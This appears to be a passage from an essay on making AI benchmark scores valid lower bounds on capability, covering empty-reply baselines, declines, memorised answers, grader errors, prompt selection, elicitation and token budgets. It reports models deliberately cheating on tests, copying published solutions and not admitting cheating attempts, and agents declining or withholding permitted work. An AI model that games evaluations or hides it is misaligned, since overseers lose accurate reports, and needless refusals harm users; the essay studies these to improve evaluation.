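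In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned only empty replies. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Only 6% of the retail tasks were impossible, so an agent could gain much less from empty replies there. They found a similar problem in WebArena, a test of web-browsing agents, where the grader accepted an empty reply to questions that have no answer.

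An agent that does nothing can't handle airline bookings, so its 38% score can't be a lower bound on that ability. The flaw also makes other agents' scores hard to interpret. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on 50 of the airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, GPT-5 scored 30%, o3 scored 20% and DeepSeek R1 scored 10%.

If 19 of those 50 tasks (38%) are impossible and reward inaction, at least eight of Claude's 27 passes came from the 31 possible tasks, which required action. That puts its lower bound on the possible tasks at about 26%. GPT-5's 15 passes could all have come from impossible tasks, so its lower bound on the possible ones is zero. It must also have failed at least four tasks that it could have passed by doing nothing. It may well have been a capable agent that tried too hard to help, but the published score isn't enough to confirm that.

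Reporting results separately for possible and impossible tasks would fix most of this. In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues also ask benchmark authors to report suitable baselines, and an agent that returns nothing is about the easiest baseline to run.

### When doing nothing is a move

In some tasks, doing nothing is a legal move. A poker player can fold, and a trader can hold cash. The grader can't simply mark these moves as declines, because they are often the best choice and their results count like those of any other move.

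Suppose testers give several trading agents $10,000 each for a month in which share prices fall by 10%. An agent that refuses to give or act on financial advice never trades, so it finishes with $10,000 and beats every agent that bought a broad fund on the first day and held it. Its rank is not good evidence of skill, because the same policy would have put it near the bottom in a month when prices rose.

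An agent that declines every task can score below zero. In two-player poker, both players have to put in a stake before some or all of the cards are dealt. If the stakes are one chip and two chips, and the players swap them after every hand, a player who always folds against an opponent who always raises loses an average of 1.5 chips per hand, or 150 over 100 hands. Against the same opponent, an agent that loses 50 chips over 100 hands has done 100 chips better than folding, while one that loses 200 has done 50 chips worse. Without the folding baseline, a reader might conclude that both agents were bad. Luck has a large effect over 100 hands, so real tests need many more.

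Comparing an agent with a baseline still doesn't show why the agent did nothing. An agent that holds cash all month may have judged the market correctly, or it may decline all trades. Testers can find out more by including periods when trading is profitable and periods when it isn't, and giving the agent enough information to tell them apart. An agent that does nothing in both is no better than the baseline, even if holding cash avoided losses when the market fell.

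For the same reason, Liu and Han left out 134 of their candidate pairs. In those pairs, even the complete request required only looking something up or logging in, so an agent that never changed anything would have been right both times and scored 100.

### Whether declines should earn credit

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue for rewarding justified pauses. A user can ignore a chatbot's mistaken text, but an agent's mistake may be a deleted record or a payment that can't be reversed. They call the incentive to proceed despite such risks "compliance bias". In AgentBench's database tasks, for example, an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets the same score as one that checked it first. They also point out that some tests of web agents give a score of zero both for exposing a customer's card details and for declining the task.

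These are strong reasons to change scores that developers use to train models or choose which one to release, but weaker reasons to change scores used to judge ability. If the question is whether an agent could break into a server, giving credit for declining would only raise the score of an agent that hadn't shown the skill, even if declining was proper.

Credit for declines can also reward agents that stop for no good reason. In *AgentAbstain*, full credit for silent inaction would have raised Kimi K2.5's score by 24 points. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian accept that refusing too much is a failure. They tested software that forces an agent to pause when it lacks information or permission. The software blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, but the agents remained usable in only 75% to 92% of the scenarios where they had permission to act.

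Testers can use different scoring rules for different tasks. They can decide before the test which tasks an agent should decline, give credit for declining those, and report the result as a measure of judgement. On all other tasks, a decline should earn nothing. Testers should state this in the prompt, because the results for Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that a model may otherwise withhold answers it could have given. The share of these other tasks that the agent solves is then a lower bound on its ability.

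Labelling the tasks is difficult. Liu and Han read 231 candidate pairs by hand to check that the agent should have held back on the incomplete version. They threw out eight, mostly because the supposedly missing information was available elsewhere in the conversation or wasn't needed. In another 27, the agent could safely have done part of what the user asked, such as putting on the parking brake when the tool for locking the car doors was missing.

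## Successes that overstate ability

An agent's score is a lower bound on its ability only if the agent solved the tasks it got credit for. It can also get credit because it saw the answer during training, because it found a way to pass the test without doing the task, or because the grader accepted wrong work.

### Answers learned in advance

Developers train language models on text from the internet, where many benchmarks are also published. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this as one reason the company stopped reporting results on the benchmark, whose 500 tasks are past bugs in public Python projects. For some tasks, every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the description. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden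 tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measures how much such recall can add to a score. The researchers tested four base models, which have had only the first, general stage of training. They gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, that were not in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with the reference solutions, and copied a typing error from the original.

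The researchers then marked every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last of the four models. Its HumanEval score fell from 100 to 3.66. A model that has memorised a problem may still be able to solve it, so 3.66 probably understates ERNIE's programming ability by a wide margin. A corrected score can also be too high, because the method detects only questions that a model writes out almost word for word.

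Testers can also check for memorisation by changing the tasks. On 89 coding tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% in their original form and 68.0% in versions with different requirements or starting code. Some of the drop may be because the new versions were harder. A music task gave more direct evidence of memorisation. The task asked for a four-part harmony without setting any vocal ranges, but when the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, the model included all four ranges that the hidden tests check.

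### Shortcuts during the test

An agent can also find an answer while the test is running, or satisfy an automatic grader without doing the task. NIST searched its own test records for both and found relatively few successes on most of its benchmarks, but many more attempts. Every model that Britain's AI Security Institute examined in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried to cheat at least some of the time, so the institute's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing scores.

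Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 runs that had passed. On SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, they confirmed deliberate shortcuts on 24% of the passed tasks they compared for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Claude Fable 5, 11% for the later Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra. These comparisons are rough because network access and other settings differed between runs. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the tasks than Fable 5, which had used shortcuts on 12 of those 13. Fable 5 therefore probably couldn't have solved most of those 12 tasks properly.

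Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, a study from July, audited 2,385 runs across 15 benchmarks. They argue that a score supports a claim about an ability only if agents need that ability to succeed. They describe five ways in which a test can expose a shortcut:

- **Answer source:** the agent can find a published solution.
- **Hidden state:** the agent can reach information that the testers meant to withhold.
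- **Generation mechanism:** the way the testers generated the task gives away the answer.
- **Interaction feedback:** scores or hints during the run reveal the target.
- **Evaluation pipeline:** the scoring process itself has a fault that earns credit.

Shao and colleagues found misleading credit in 67.0% of 494 passing runs on Frontier Science, a set of science questions, and in 24 of 36 runs on AutoLab. They counted reading a withheld file against a run only when it affected the credited result. No other group of runs exceeded 21.7%, and five groups had no cases. Some groups contained only runs that already looked suspicious, so their percentages don't describe the whole benchmark.

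Testers need a comparable result obtained honestly to measure how far a score falls without the shortcut. Shao and colleagues had such a result in five cases, where scores fell by between 0.447 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest fall came from an empty submission that had received full marks. These are individual cases, and the typical fall across the benchmarks could be much smaller.

On Frontier Science, most of the flagged agents had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. The benchmark was meant to test whether agents could work out the answer themselves, and these passes are not evidence of that ability. Finding the right paper is still a useful skill, and a researcher might be happy with the result.

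### Graders that make mistakes

A grader can credit wrong work even when the agent hasn't looked for a shortcut, as with the airline test that passed an agent for doing nothing. *NFTBench* (2026) tests agents on transactions involving digital collectibles. A grader that checked only the final state accepted 63 of 3,195 runs that a full check rejected. In 43 of them, the agent had granted a permission the task forbade.

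Graders also reject correct work. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (July 2026) re-examined 150 runs, scored as failures by five benchmarks, in which agents operated websites or desktop software. They judged 15.3% of these verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of the runs the agent had done the task, and in another 4.7% the task was broken. One broken task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

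The error rate ranged from zero in 24 runs on WorkArena to about 22% on WebArena and AssistantBench, though each benchmark contributed few runs. The verdicts were also hard to judge. Two groups of people and two language models reviewed the same 104 runs, and the share of verdicts they called wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%.

When a grader wrongly rejects correct solutions, the lower bound is still valid but lower than it should be, and the upper bound can be too low to be valid. In the earlier example, the agent solved 40 tasks, failed 25 and declined 35, which gave bounds of 40% and 75%. If the grader had wrongly rejected 10.7% of the 25 failures, correcting the errors would add nearly three solved tasks and raise the bounds to about 43% and 78%.

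Testers can't assume that the two kinds of error cancel out. Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures, so their results don't show how often graders pass wrong work. On some tests, the errors may be mostly of one kind. When experts reviewed 58 verdicts for *Benchmark Factory* (2026), the five they judged wrong were all "fail" verdicts. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes graders that rejected correct answers written in an equivalent mathematical form.

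The same faulty task can lower one agent's score and raise another's. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that required particular details of the original programmer's fix. An agent that writes a different but correct fix fails such a test, while one that remembers the original can pass.

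### Correcting the lower bound

Suppose an audit establishes that at most a share λ of an agent's credited successes is invalid. At least a share 1 − λ is then real, so:

ability ≥ (1 − λ) × score

Suppose an agent scores 40% on 100 tasks and λ is 10%. At most four of its 40 credited successes are invalid, so its ability is at least 0.9 × 40%, or 36%. Its ability could be higher, because it might have been able to solve those four tasks properly.

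λ is a share of the successes, not of all the tasks. If ten of the 100 tasks were invalid successes, λ would be 25% and the lower bound would be 30%. At the rate found on Frontier Science, a score of 40% would support a lower bound of only about 13%.

Testers might instead leave the invalid successes out of the calculation. In the first example, this would give 36 out of 96, or 37.5%. That isn't a safe lower bound, because the agent might have failed all four excluded tasks if it hadn't used a shortcut.

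When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. Counting the cheating runs as failures gave about 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. Discarding them gave 71 hours but left no data for several of the informative long tasks. Counting them as failures is the choice that fits a lower bound, although the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5 to 40 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

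The formula requires an upper limit on λ, and a quick check gives only a loose one. Suppose an agent passes 400 of 1,000 tasks, and reviewers read a random 30 of those passes and find no problems. With 95% confidence, they can rule out only values of λ above roughly 10%. NIST warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating and suggests using AI tools to read more transcripts.

Those tools miss cases too. The AI judge that Shao and colleagues used caught 29 of 38 runs that people had labelled as copying from a source. If a judge with that detection rate flags 7.6% of passes and raises no false alarms, the true share is about 10%. Asking the agents isn't a reliable alternative, because AISI found that models often didn't acknowledge their attempts to cheat. Testers also can't safely reuse a value of λ from an earlier model, given how much the rate changed between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

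### Choosing the best of twenty prompts

Even if every success is real, a score can be too high because testers tried several settings and reported the best one. Suppose they try twenty prompts, each with a true success rate of 50%, and run each on 100 tasks with independent noise. The standard deviation of each result is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or five percentage points. The highest of twenty such results is, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the true rate:

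50% + 1.87 × 5% ≈ 59%

The winning prompt is no better than the others. Any one prompt has about a 4% chance of scoring 59% or more, but there is about a 60% chance that at least one of the twenty will. Even after the usual allowance for sampling error, a result of 59% gives a lower bound of about 51%, which is above the true rate.

The agent solved those 59 tasks in those runs, but that doesn't show it would succeed on at least 59% of similar tasks with this prompt.

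To correct this, testers can run the winning prompt on new tasks that weren't used to choose it. The luck that made it win doesn't carry over, so its expected score is 50%. If it scores 50% on 100 new tasks, the usual allowance gives a valid lower bound of about 42%. Testers have to report the new result whatever it is, since repeating the process until they get a good score would bring the problem back. If they have no new tasks, they can make a larger allowance for the twenty comparisons, which lowers the bound on the original 59% to about 45%.

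Some prompts are better than others, and that advantage persists on a fresh test. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for separating real gains from luck. When all the prompts are equally good, the winner's lead is entirely luck. If the twenty prompts' true success rates also had a standard deviation of five points, the winner would lead the average by about 13 points, and roughly half of that would be real.

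In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open models on mathematics and law questions. When they chose the best prompt and reported its score on the same questions, the average result was about one to three points above their reference estimate. Part of that gap arises because the two methods estimate different things. But a few points can change the conclusion when the gains from prompt tuning are small. In one set of 44 comparisons, the chosen prompt's score and the reference estimate agreed only 21 times on whether tuning had beaten the default prompt.

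### One success and reliable ability

Ability here means reliable success, and a single success may be luck. If an agent actually breaks into a test server in one of 20 runs, a break-in is possible under those conditions, but the 95% lower bound on the agent's success rate is only about 0.3%. With 18 successes in 20 runs, the lower bound would be about 72%.

An attacker who can retry freely may still need only one success. An agent that succeeds in 5% of runs has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent runs. A company that needs its accounts done correctly every month couldn't rely on the same agent. El Filali and Bedar (2026) write in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that "a single correct output, more than ever, proves nothing". That is reasonable for the company but too strong for someone defending a server.

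Even the weaker claim requires that the success wasn't a coincidence, which is a condition in Harding and Sharadin's definition of ability. An agent that guesses at random on a four-option question has a 99.7% chance of being right at least once in 20 tries, so one correct answer in 20 doesn't show that an agent can solve the question. Lucky guesses are much less likely when the answer is a long string of text, such as the flags in Cybench's hacking exercises. NIST found that agents often tried to guess these flags but never succeeded.

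Other lucky successes are harder to classify. *AgentLens* (2026) examined how agents reached their solutions in 1,136 passing coding runs and labelled 10.7% of the runs "Lucky Passes", in which the agent produced a correct repair through a weak process. If the agent made the repair without a shortcut, the pass shouldn't count towards λ. But it is weak evidence that the agent would succeed again, so testers would need to repeat the task several times to find out.

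## How prompts, tools and compute move the score

Even with every invalid success removed, a score S(*c*) describes only one set of test conditions, *c*. Someone worried about misuse will usually want the highest S(*c*) that anyone has found, but nobody can try every combination of settings, so someone may always find a higher score.

### Better tools and more attempts

Barnett and Thiergart describe how GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. (In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data to a piece of memory than that memory can hold.) Researchers on Project Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% of the vulnerabilities on a single attempt and 100% when it could make several.

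The scaffold raised the score from 5% to 71%, and retries raised it to 100%. The 100% figure therefore applies to an attacker who can retry and can see whether an exploit has worked.

The 5% was a valid lower bound, but Meta, which ran the original test, used it to rule out dangerous hacking ability. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) agrees that the model lacked dangerous hacking abilities but thinks Meta's reasoning was wrong.

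The same essay compares two testers' results on part of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic reported 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the earlier Sonnet 3.6. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on those tasks. The two results for Sonnet 3.6 differ by 0.30, ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models.

Anthropic said that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, but says there may have been a good reason. If the two set-ups differed, each score can be a correct lower bound for its own conditions. But a reader who saw only the 0.21 score would have badly underestimated what Sonnet 3.6 could do.

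Changing the number of attempts can affect the score even more. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic once planned to give its models ten tries at each task, reasoning that developers could probably get a model that succeeds 10% of the time to succeed much more often. But one success in ten tries doesn't confirm that further work would raise the success rate that much.

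### Elicitation as a procedure

Cases like these led evaluators to write down how much effort a tester should make before trusting a low score. METR published guidelines in 2024 for estimating what a model could do after a moderate amount of further improvement. The steps are roughly these:

1. Train the model, at least lightly, to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffold available.
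2. Run it on a development set of tasks and sort its failures. "Spurious" failures have an easy fix that works on almost any task, and "real" failures have no obvious fix. "Tradeoffs" have a fix that helps on some tasks but may hurt on others.
3. Fix the spurious failures and work on the rest. Stop after addressing every major type, or after addressing the five most important causes if new types keep appearing.
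4. Run the model on a separate test set. Correct any spurious failures there, but leave the real ones as failures.
5. Look for warning signs, such as low success on easy tasks or very different results from repeated runs.
6. Check the whole procedure on a reference model whose score the testers can roughly predict.
7. Read every test run that fell short of full marks, explain why it did, and declare that no easy way to improve the results dramatically is known to the team.

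Most declines count as spurious failures. METR's examples include refusing on ethical grounds, giving up with plenty of budget left, and waiting for a confirmation that will never come. If an agent runs out of tokens because it carefully checks every step, that counts as a tradeoff instead.

At step 4, testers may fix a spurious failure and rerun the task, patch it and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. Counting a decline as a success is prudent when the aim is to rule out danger, but the score is then no longer a lower bound. Rerunning avoids this because the agent still has to solve the task.

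When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way, and it described its recommendations as informed guesses. Its current procedure, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still separates development tasks from test tasks. Testers use the development set to choose a scaffold for each model and fix spurious failures. They then run each test task six times, look for cheating, and check whether the model had enough tokens.

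*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, summarises the institute's checklist for its own teams. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and keep test answers from leaking into the material they use to tune the agent. They fix obvious failures, make sure the agent has suitable tools, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They report what worked and what failed in a consistent format, so that colleagues don't repeat experiments.

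AISI also matches its testing effort to the resources of the attackers it is worried about. An amateur may have one prompt and a small budget, while a well-funded group can build a scaffold in which several copies of a model check one another's work. The same model can therefore have a different lower bound for each kind of attacker.

Since then, the main refinement has been to vary the compute budget. A tester who follows either procedure carefully but uses only one small budget can still get a misleadingly low score.

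### Scores over a range of budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the token budget affects scores. The AISI-led team ran six models, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks with the same basic scaffold. Each run was capped at 5 million to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When an agent's history grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary.

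An agent could also submit up to 999 answers in a run, but a second model ended the run if three answers in a row were essentially the same. In half the runs, the agent learned whether each answer was correct, while in the other half it learned only that its answer had been saved. Each model made five runs per task under each condition.

For any number of tokens *t*, the researchers could then calculate:

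S(*t*) = share of runs that had produced a correct answer by *t* tokens

(HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, gives partial marks, so they averaged each run's best mark so far.) The resulting curve can't fall as *t* grows. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the usual published level to the largest one tested. Where published budgets vary, the starting point is the largest of them.

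| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

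The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks, so a gain of 11.7 points is less than one and a half tasks per model. The gains on the software benchmarks are small partly because some published budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this work and related experiments, reports a gain of about 25% on those two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

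On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. A model giving medical advice in a test has no comparable way to check its advice.

The hacking results show the opposite pattern. AISI had already run ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks with budgets of up to 50 million tokens. For around 8% of the tasks, no model succeeded with a budget below 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. The Last Ones, a longer exercise that simulates a network attack, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

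McFadyen and colleagues call a score curve nearly flat if, over the last doubling of the token budget, it gains less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points for the doubling. By this standard, all ten models were still improving on the hacking tasks at 50 million tokens, as were all six on TerminalBench at 10 million. Their final scores are therefore lower bounds on what they could score with more tokens, even with the same scaffold.

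Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. They solved harder tasks and, on most benchmarks, succeeded more consistently on the tasks they could solve. The researchers counted a task as solvable by a model only if at least two separate runs solved it, which excludes single lucky successes. But AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

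#### Getting an answer and recognising it

A run counted as solved if any of its answers was correct, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. Someone without an answer key would have less success with the same model. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro.

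Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam. Extra submissions added 25.2 points when models learned whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when they didn't. Attackers often get this feedback just by seeing whether a break-in worked. Researchers asking open scientific questions usually get no such feedback, so the score with feedback is not a lower bound on what the model would do for them.

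*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found less benefit from extra compute. In tests of ten models on general agent tasks, performance levelled off as runs got longer, and parallel attempts gave limited gains because agents often failed to pick out their own correct answers. The study excluded methods that compress an agent's history, while McFadyen and colleagues used one, so differences in how the agents handled long runs may explain some of the disagreement.

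### Runs that the budget cuts off

A run that uses up its budget shows only that the agent hadn't finished by then, not that it can't do the task. Statisticians call such an observation censored. In a medical study that ends after five years, a patient who is still alive has a survival time of at least five years, and recording a death at that point would be a mistake. Marking a cut-off run as a failure of ability is a similar mistake.

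Suppose a test has 25 tasks at each of four lengths, measured by how long a person would take: 15 minutes, one hour, four hours and 16 hours. An agent can do all of them, but it needs a million tokens for each hour of human work.

| Budget per task (tokens) | Solved | Cut off | Longest task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 25 | 75 | 15 minutes |
| 2.5 million | 50 | 50 | 1 hour |
| 5 million | 75 | 25 | 4 hours |
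| 20 million | 100 | 0 | 16 hours |

The agent's ability with enough tokens is 100% in every row, but a tester who used only the 2.5-million-token budget would report 50%. The tester would get the same result if the agent could never do the 16-hour tasks and would work on them forever. So the tester can say only that the agent's ability with a larger budget is between 50% and 100%, as if it had declined half the tasks.

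Leaving out the cut-off runs has the same weakness as an attempted-only score, because the runs that remain are mostly the short ones.

In practice, a fixed budget does seem to cut off the longest tasks first. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared its token use with the time a skilled person would need. Token use grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. At a power of 1.0, a task twice as long needs twice as many tokens, and at 0.7 it needs about 1.6 times as many. Individual tasks varied a lot around this trend, and the trend may not hold outside software and hacking.

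AISI also estimated each model's time horizon on hacking tasks, using an 80% chance of success instead of 50%. At the current frontier, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the horizon from roughly two hours to 14. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours.

The token budget grew 20-fold while the frontier horizon grew sevenfold. If tokens were the only limit, the trend in the successful runs that used the fewest tokens would predict that the horizon grew at least 20-fold. Succeeding 80% of the time may take far more tokens than those runs used, and agents probably fail some long tasks for other reasons.

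Small token budgets can also make progress look slower than it is, because they hide more of what newer models can do. AISI had earlier estimated, using 2.5 million tokens per task, that the frontier horizon on these tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, a difference that would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five.

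#### Cut off or stopped early

A larger token budget can raise an agent's score only if the agent uses it. If an agent chooses to give up after 300,000 tokens of a 10-million-token budget, raising the limit probably won't change the result. Testers can distinguish agents that quit from agents that ran out of tokens by recording how much of the budget each run used and why it ended.

Low-budget scores read from long runs could also understate how well an agent would do if it planned for a small budget. An agent that knows it has 50 million tokens may start by reading every file, while one that knows it has 2.5 million may go straight to the most likely flaw. METR's guidelines list a related failure, in which an agent knowingly picks a strategy that is more likely to succeed eventually but less likely to succeed within its budget.

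### When the tasks run out

A test also can't measure the limit of an agent's capability if its tasks are too easy. When an agent solves every task, we know it can do at least those tasks, but not how much harder a task would have to be for it to fail.

This has become a practical problem for METR's time horizons. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is:

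probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half.

The horizon is easiest to estimate when the suite has many tasks shorter than the horizon and many longer ones. If the longest tasks take 16 hours and the agent solves 70% of them, the 50% point lies beyond the data. The formula then gives a horizon of about 37 hours if β is 1, and about 87 hours if β is 0.5. Errors in estimating β from shorter tasks can therefore change the result substantially.

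METR's suite was already short of long tasks at the start of 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* describes an expansion from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 are at least eight hours long. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. The larger suite still narrowed the uncertainty, and the top of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

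The next model used up much of that improvement. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite. A lower bound is the right way to report such a result, since a more exact number would mostly reflect the shape of the curve.

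METR has since raised the ceiling, and it published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task frontier models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

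Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that is harder to grade, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. A one-week time horizon on software tasks is therefore not a lower bound on the same model's horizon for every kind of research.

#### How much the exact figure depends on the analysis

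Horizons near the ceiling are also sensitive to the analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

The human times also have a censoring problem, because METR generally averages only the successful human attempts. If three experts finish a task in four hours and three others give up after eight, the average is four hours, which makes the task look easier than it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. Those variations concerned the human times, so they don't conflict with AISI's finding that the agents' token budget can change the trend.

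Equal ratios of human completion time may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. The step in difficulty from three minutes to 30 was therefore much smaller than the step from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases in human time.

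Declining tasks can sharply lower an agent's horizon. Suppose an agent would have a horizon of ten hours if it attempted everything, with β equal to 1, but it declines 30% of tasks at every length. To solve half of all tasks, it must succeed on 71% of those it attempts. It reaches that rate at a task length of four hours, so its horizon falls to four hours. If it declined more than half of tasks at every length, it would have no 50% horizon, because its success rate would never reach 50%.

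### Whose settings to use

Testers who compare several models must decide whether to give them all the same settings, tune the settings for each model, or accept each developer's own.

Testing models with the same settings shows what each does with the same resources and stops testers from giving their favourite model more help. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations across a wide range of matched budgets. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a language model for cybersecurity, likewise argues for fixed, disclosed budgets. It points out that OpenAI allowed 12 attempts for its published Cybench scores, so they aren't directly comparable with scores from a single attempt.

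Identical settings can favour one model over another. *Proof of Time* (2026) tested agents on judging scientific ideas, with limits of 15, 30 and 50 messages. Claude models' scores rose most steeply as the limit increased, while GPT models' scores tended to level off earlier. A limit of 15 messages for every model would therefore have put the Claude models at a greater disadvantage than a limit of 50.

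Time limits can make a slower scaffold look less capable. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compared two scaffolds, Codex and Terminus-2, running OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench. Codex scored much higher under the standard time limit, but most of its lead disappeared when both had up to 32 times as long. Terminus-2 was mainly slower, which matters to someone who needs results quickly but is little evidence that the models can do less with it.

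Even a shared set-up involves choices that affect models differently. McFadyen and colleagues had to pick a reasoning setting from each developer's own scale, "xhigh" for Anthropic and "high" for OpenAI. They also based the point at which agents summarised their history on the model with the smallest memory, so models with larger memories couldn't make full use of them.

Tuning the settings for each model gives the highest lower bound testers can find for it. This is the better choice when testers want to know whether a model has reached a dangerous level of skill. METR chooses a scaffold for each model partly for this reason, and its data show why one scaffold may not suit them all. When METR moved its tests from one software framework to another, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly lower on the same tasks, while the other three models' scores did not change significantly.

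Tuned scores also reflect the tester's effort. A team that spends a month on one model and a day on another may rank them in the wrong order, and the best of many prompts scores high partly by luck. In the RE-Bench comparison, a difference between testers was ten times the difference between models. Testers can reduce this problem by tuning each model for the same amount of time on a development set and publishing how they spent that time.

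Developers usually know their own models best, and their settings may be closest to how customers will use them. Developers' scores can fairly compare successive models from one company if the company keeps the settings the same. They are much less useful for comparing models across companies, which may differ in the number of attempts, the amount of reasoning and the scaffold. Developers also have a reason to seek high scores when advertising a product and low ones when testing it for danger. METR's guidelines list a significant drop in the score after excluding or rerunning some runs as a sign of possible gaming.

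Testing two models at a single shared budget can also hide that their ranking depends on the budget. Suppose model A scores 40% with a million tokens and 45% with ten million, while model B scores 30% and 60%. A is better for someone with a small budget and B for someone with a large one. If B's tokens cost five times as much as A's, a million of B's tokens would cost the same as five million of A's, so testers would have to choose whether to give the models equal tokens, money or time.

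## Developer safeguards and the question of which system was tested

Outside testers can choose the prompt, tools and token budget, but usually only the developer can choose the safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards sometimes passed a task to a weaker model. One testing company published two scores for it on the same science questions, and both were correct even though they were 38 points apart, because each was for a different system.

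### How Fable 5 hands over a request

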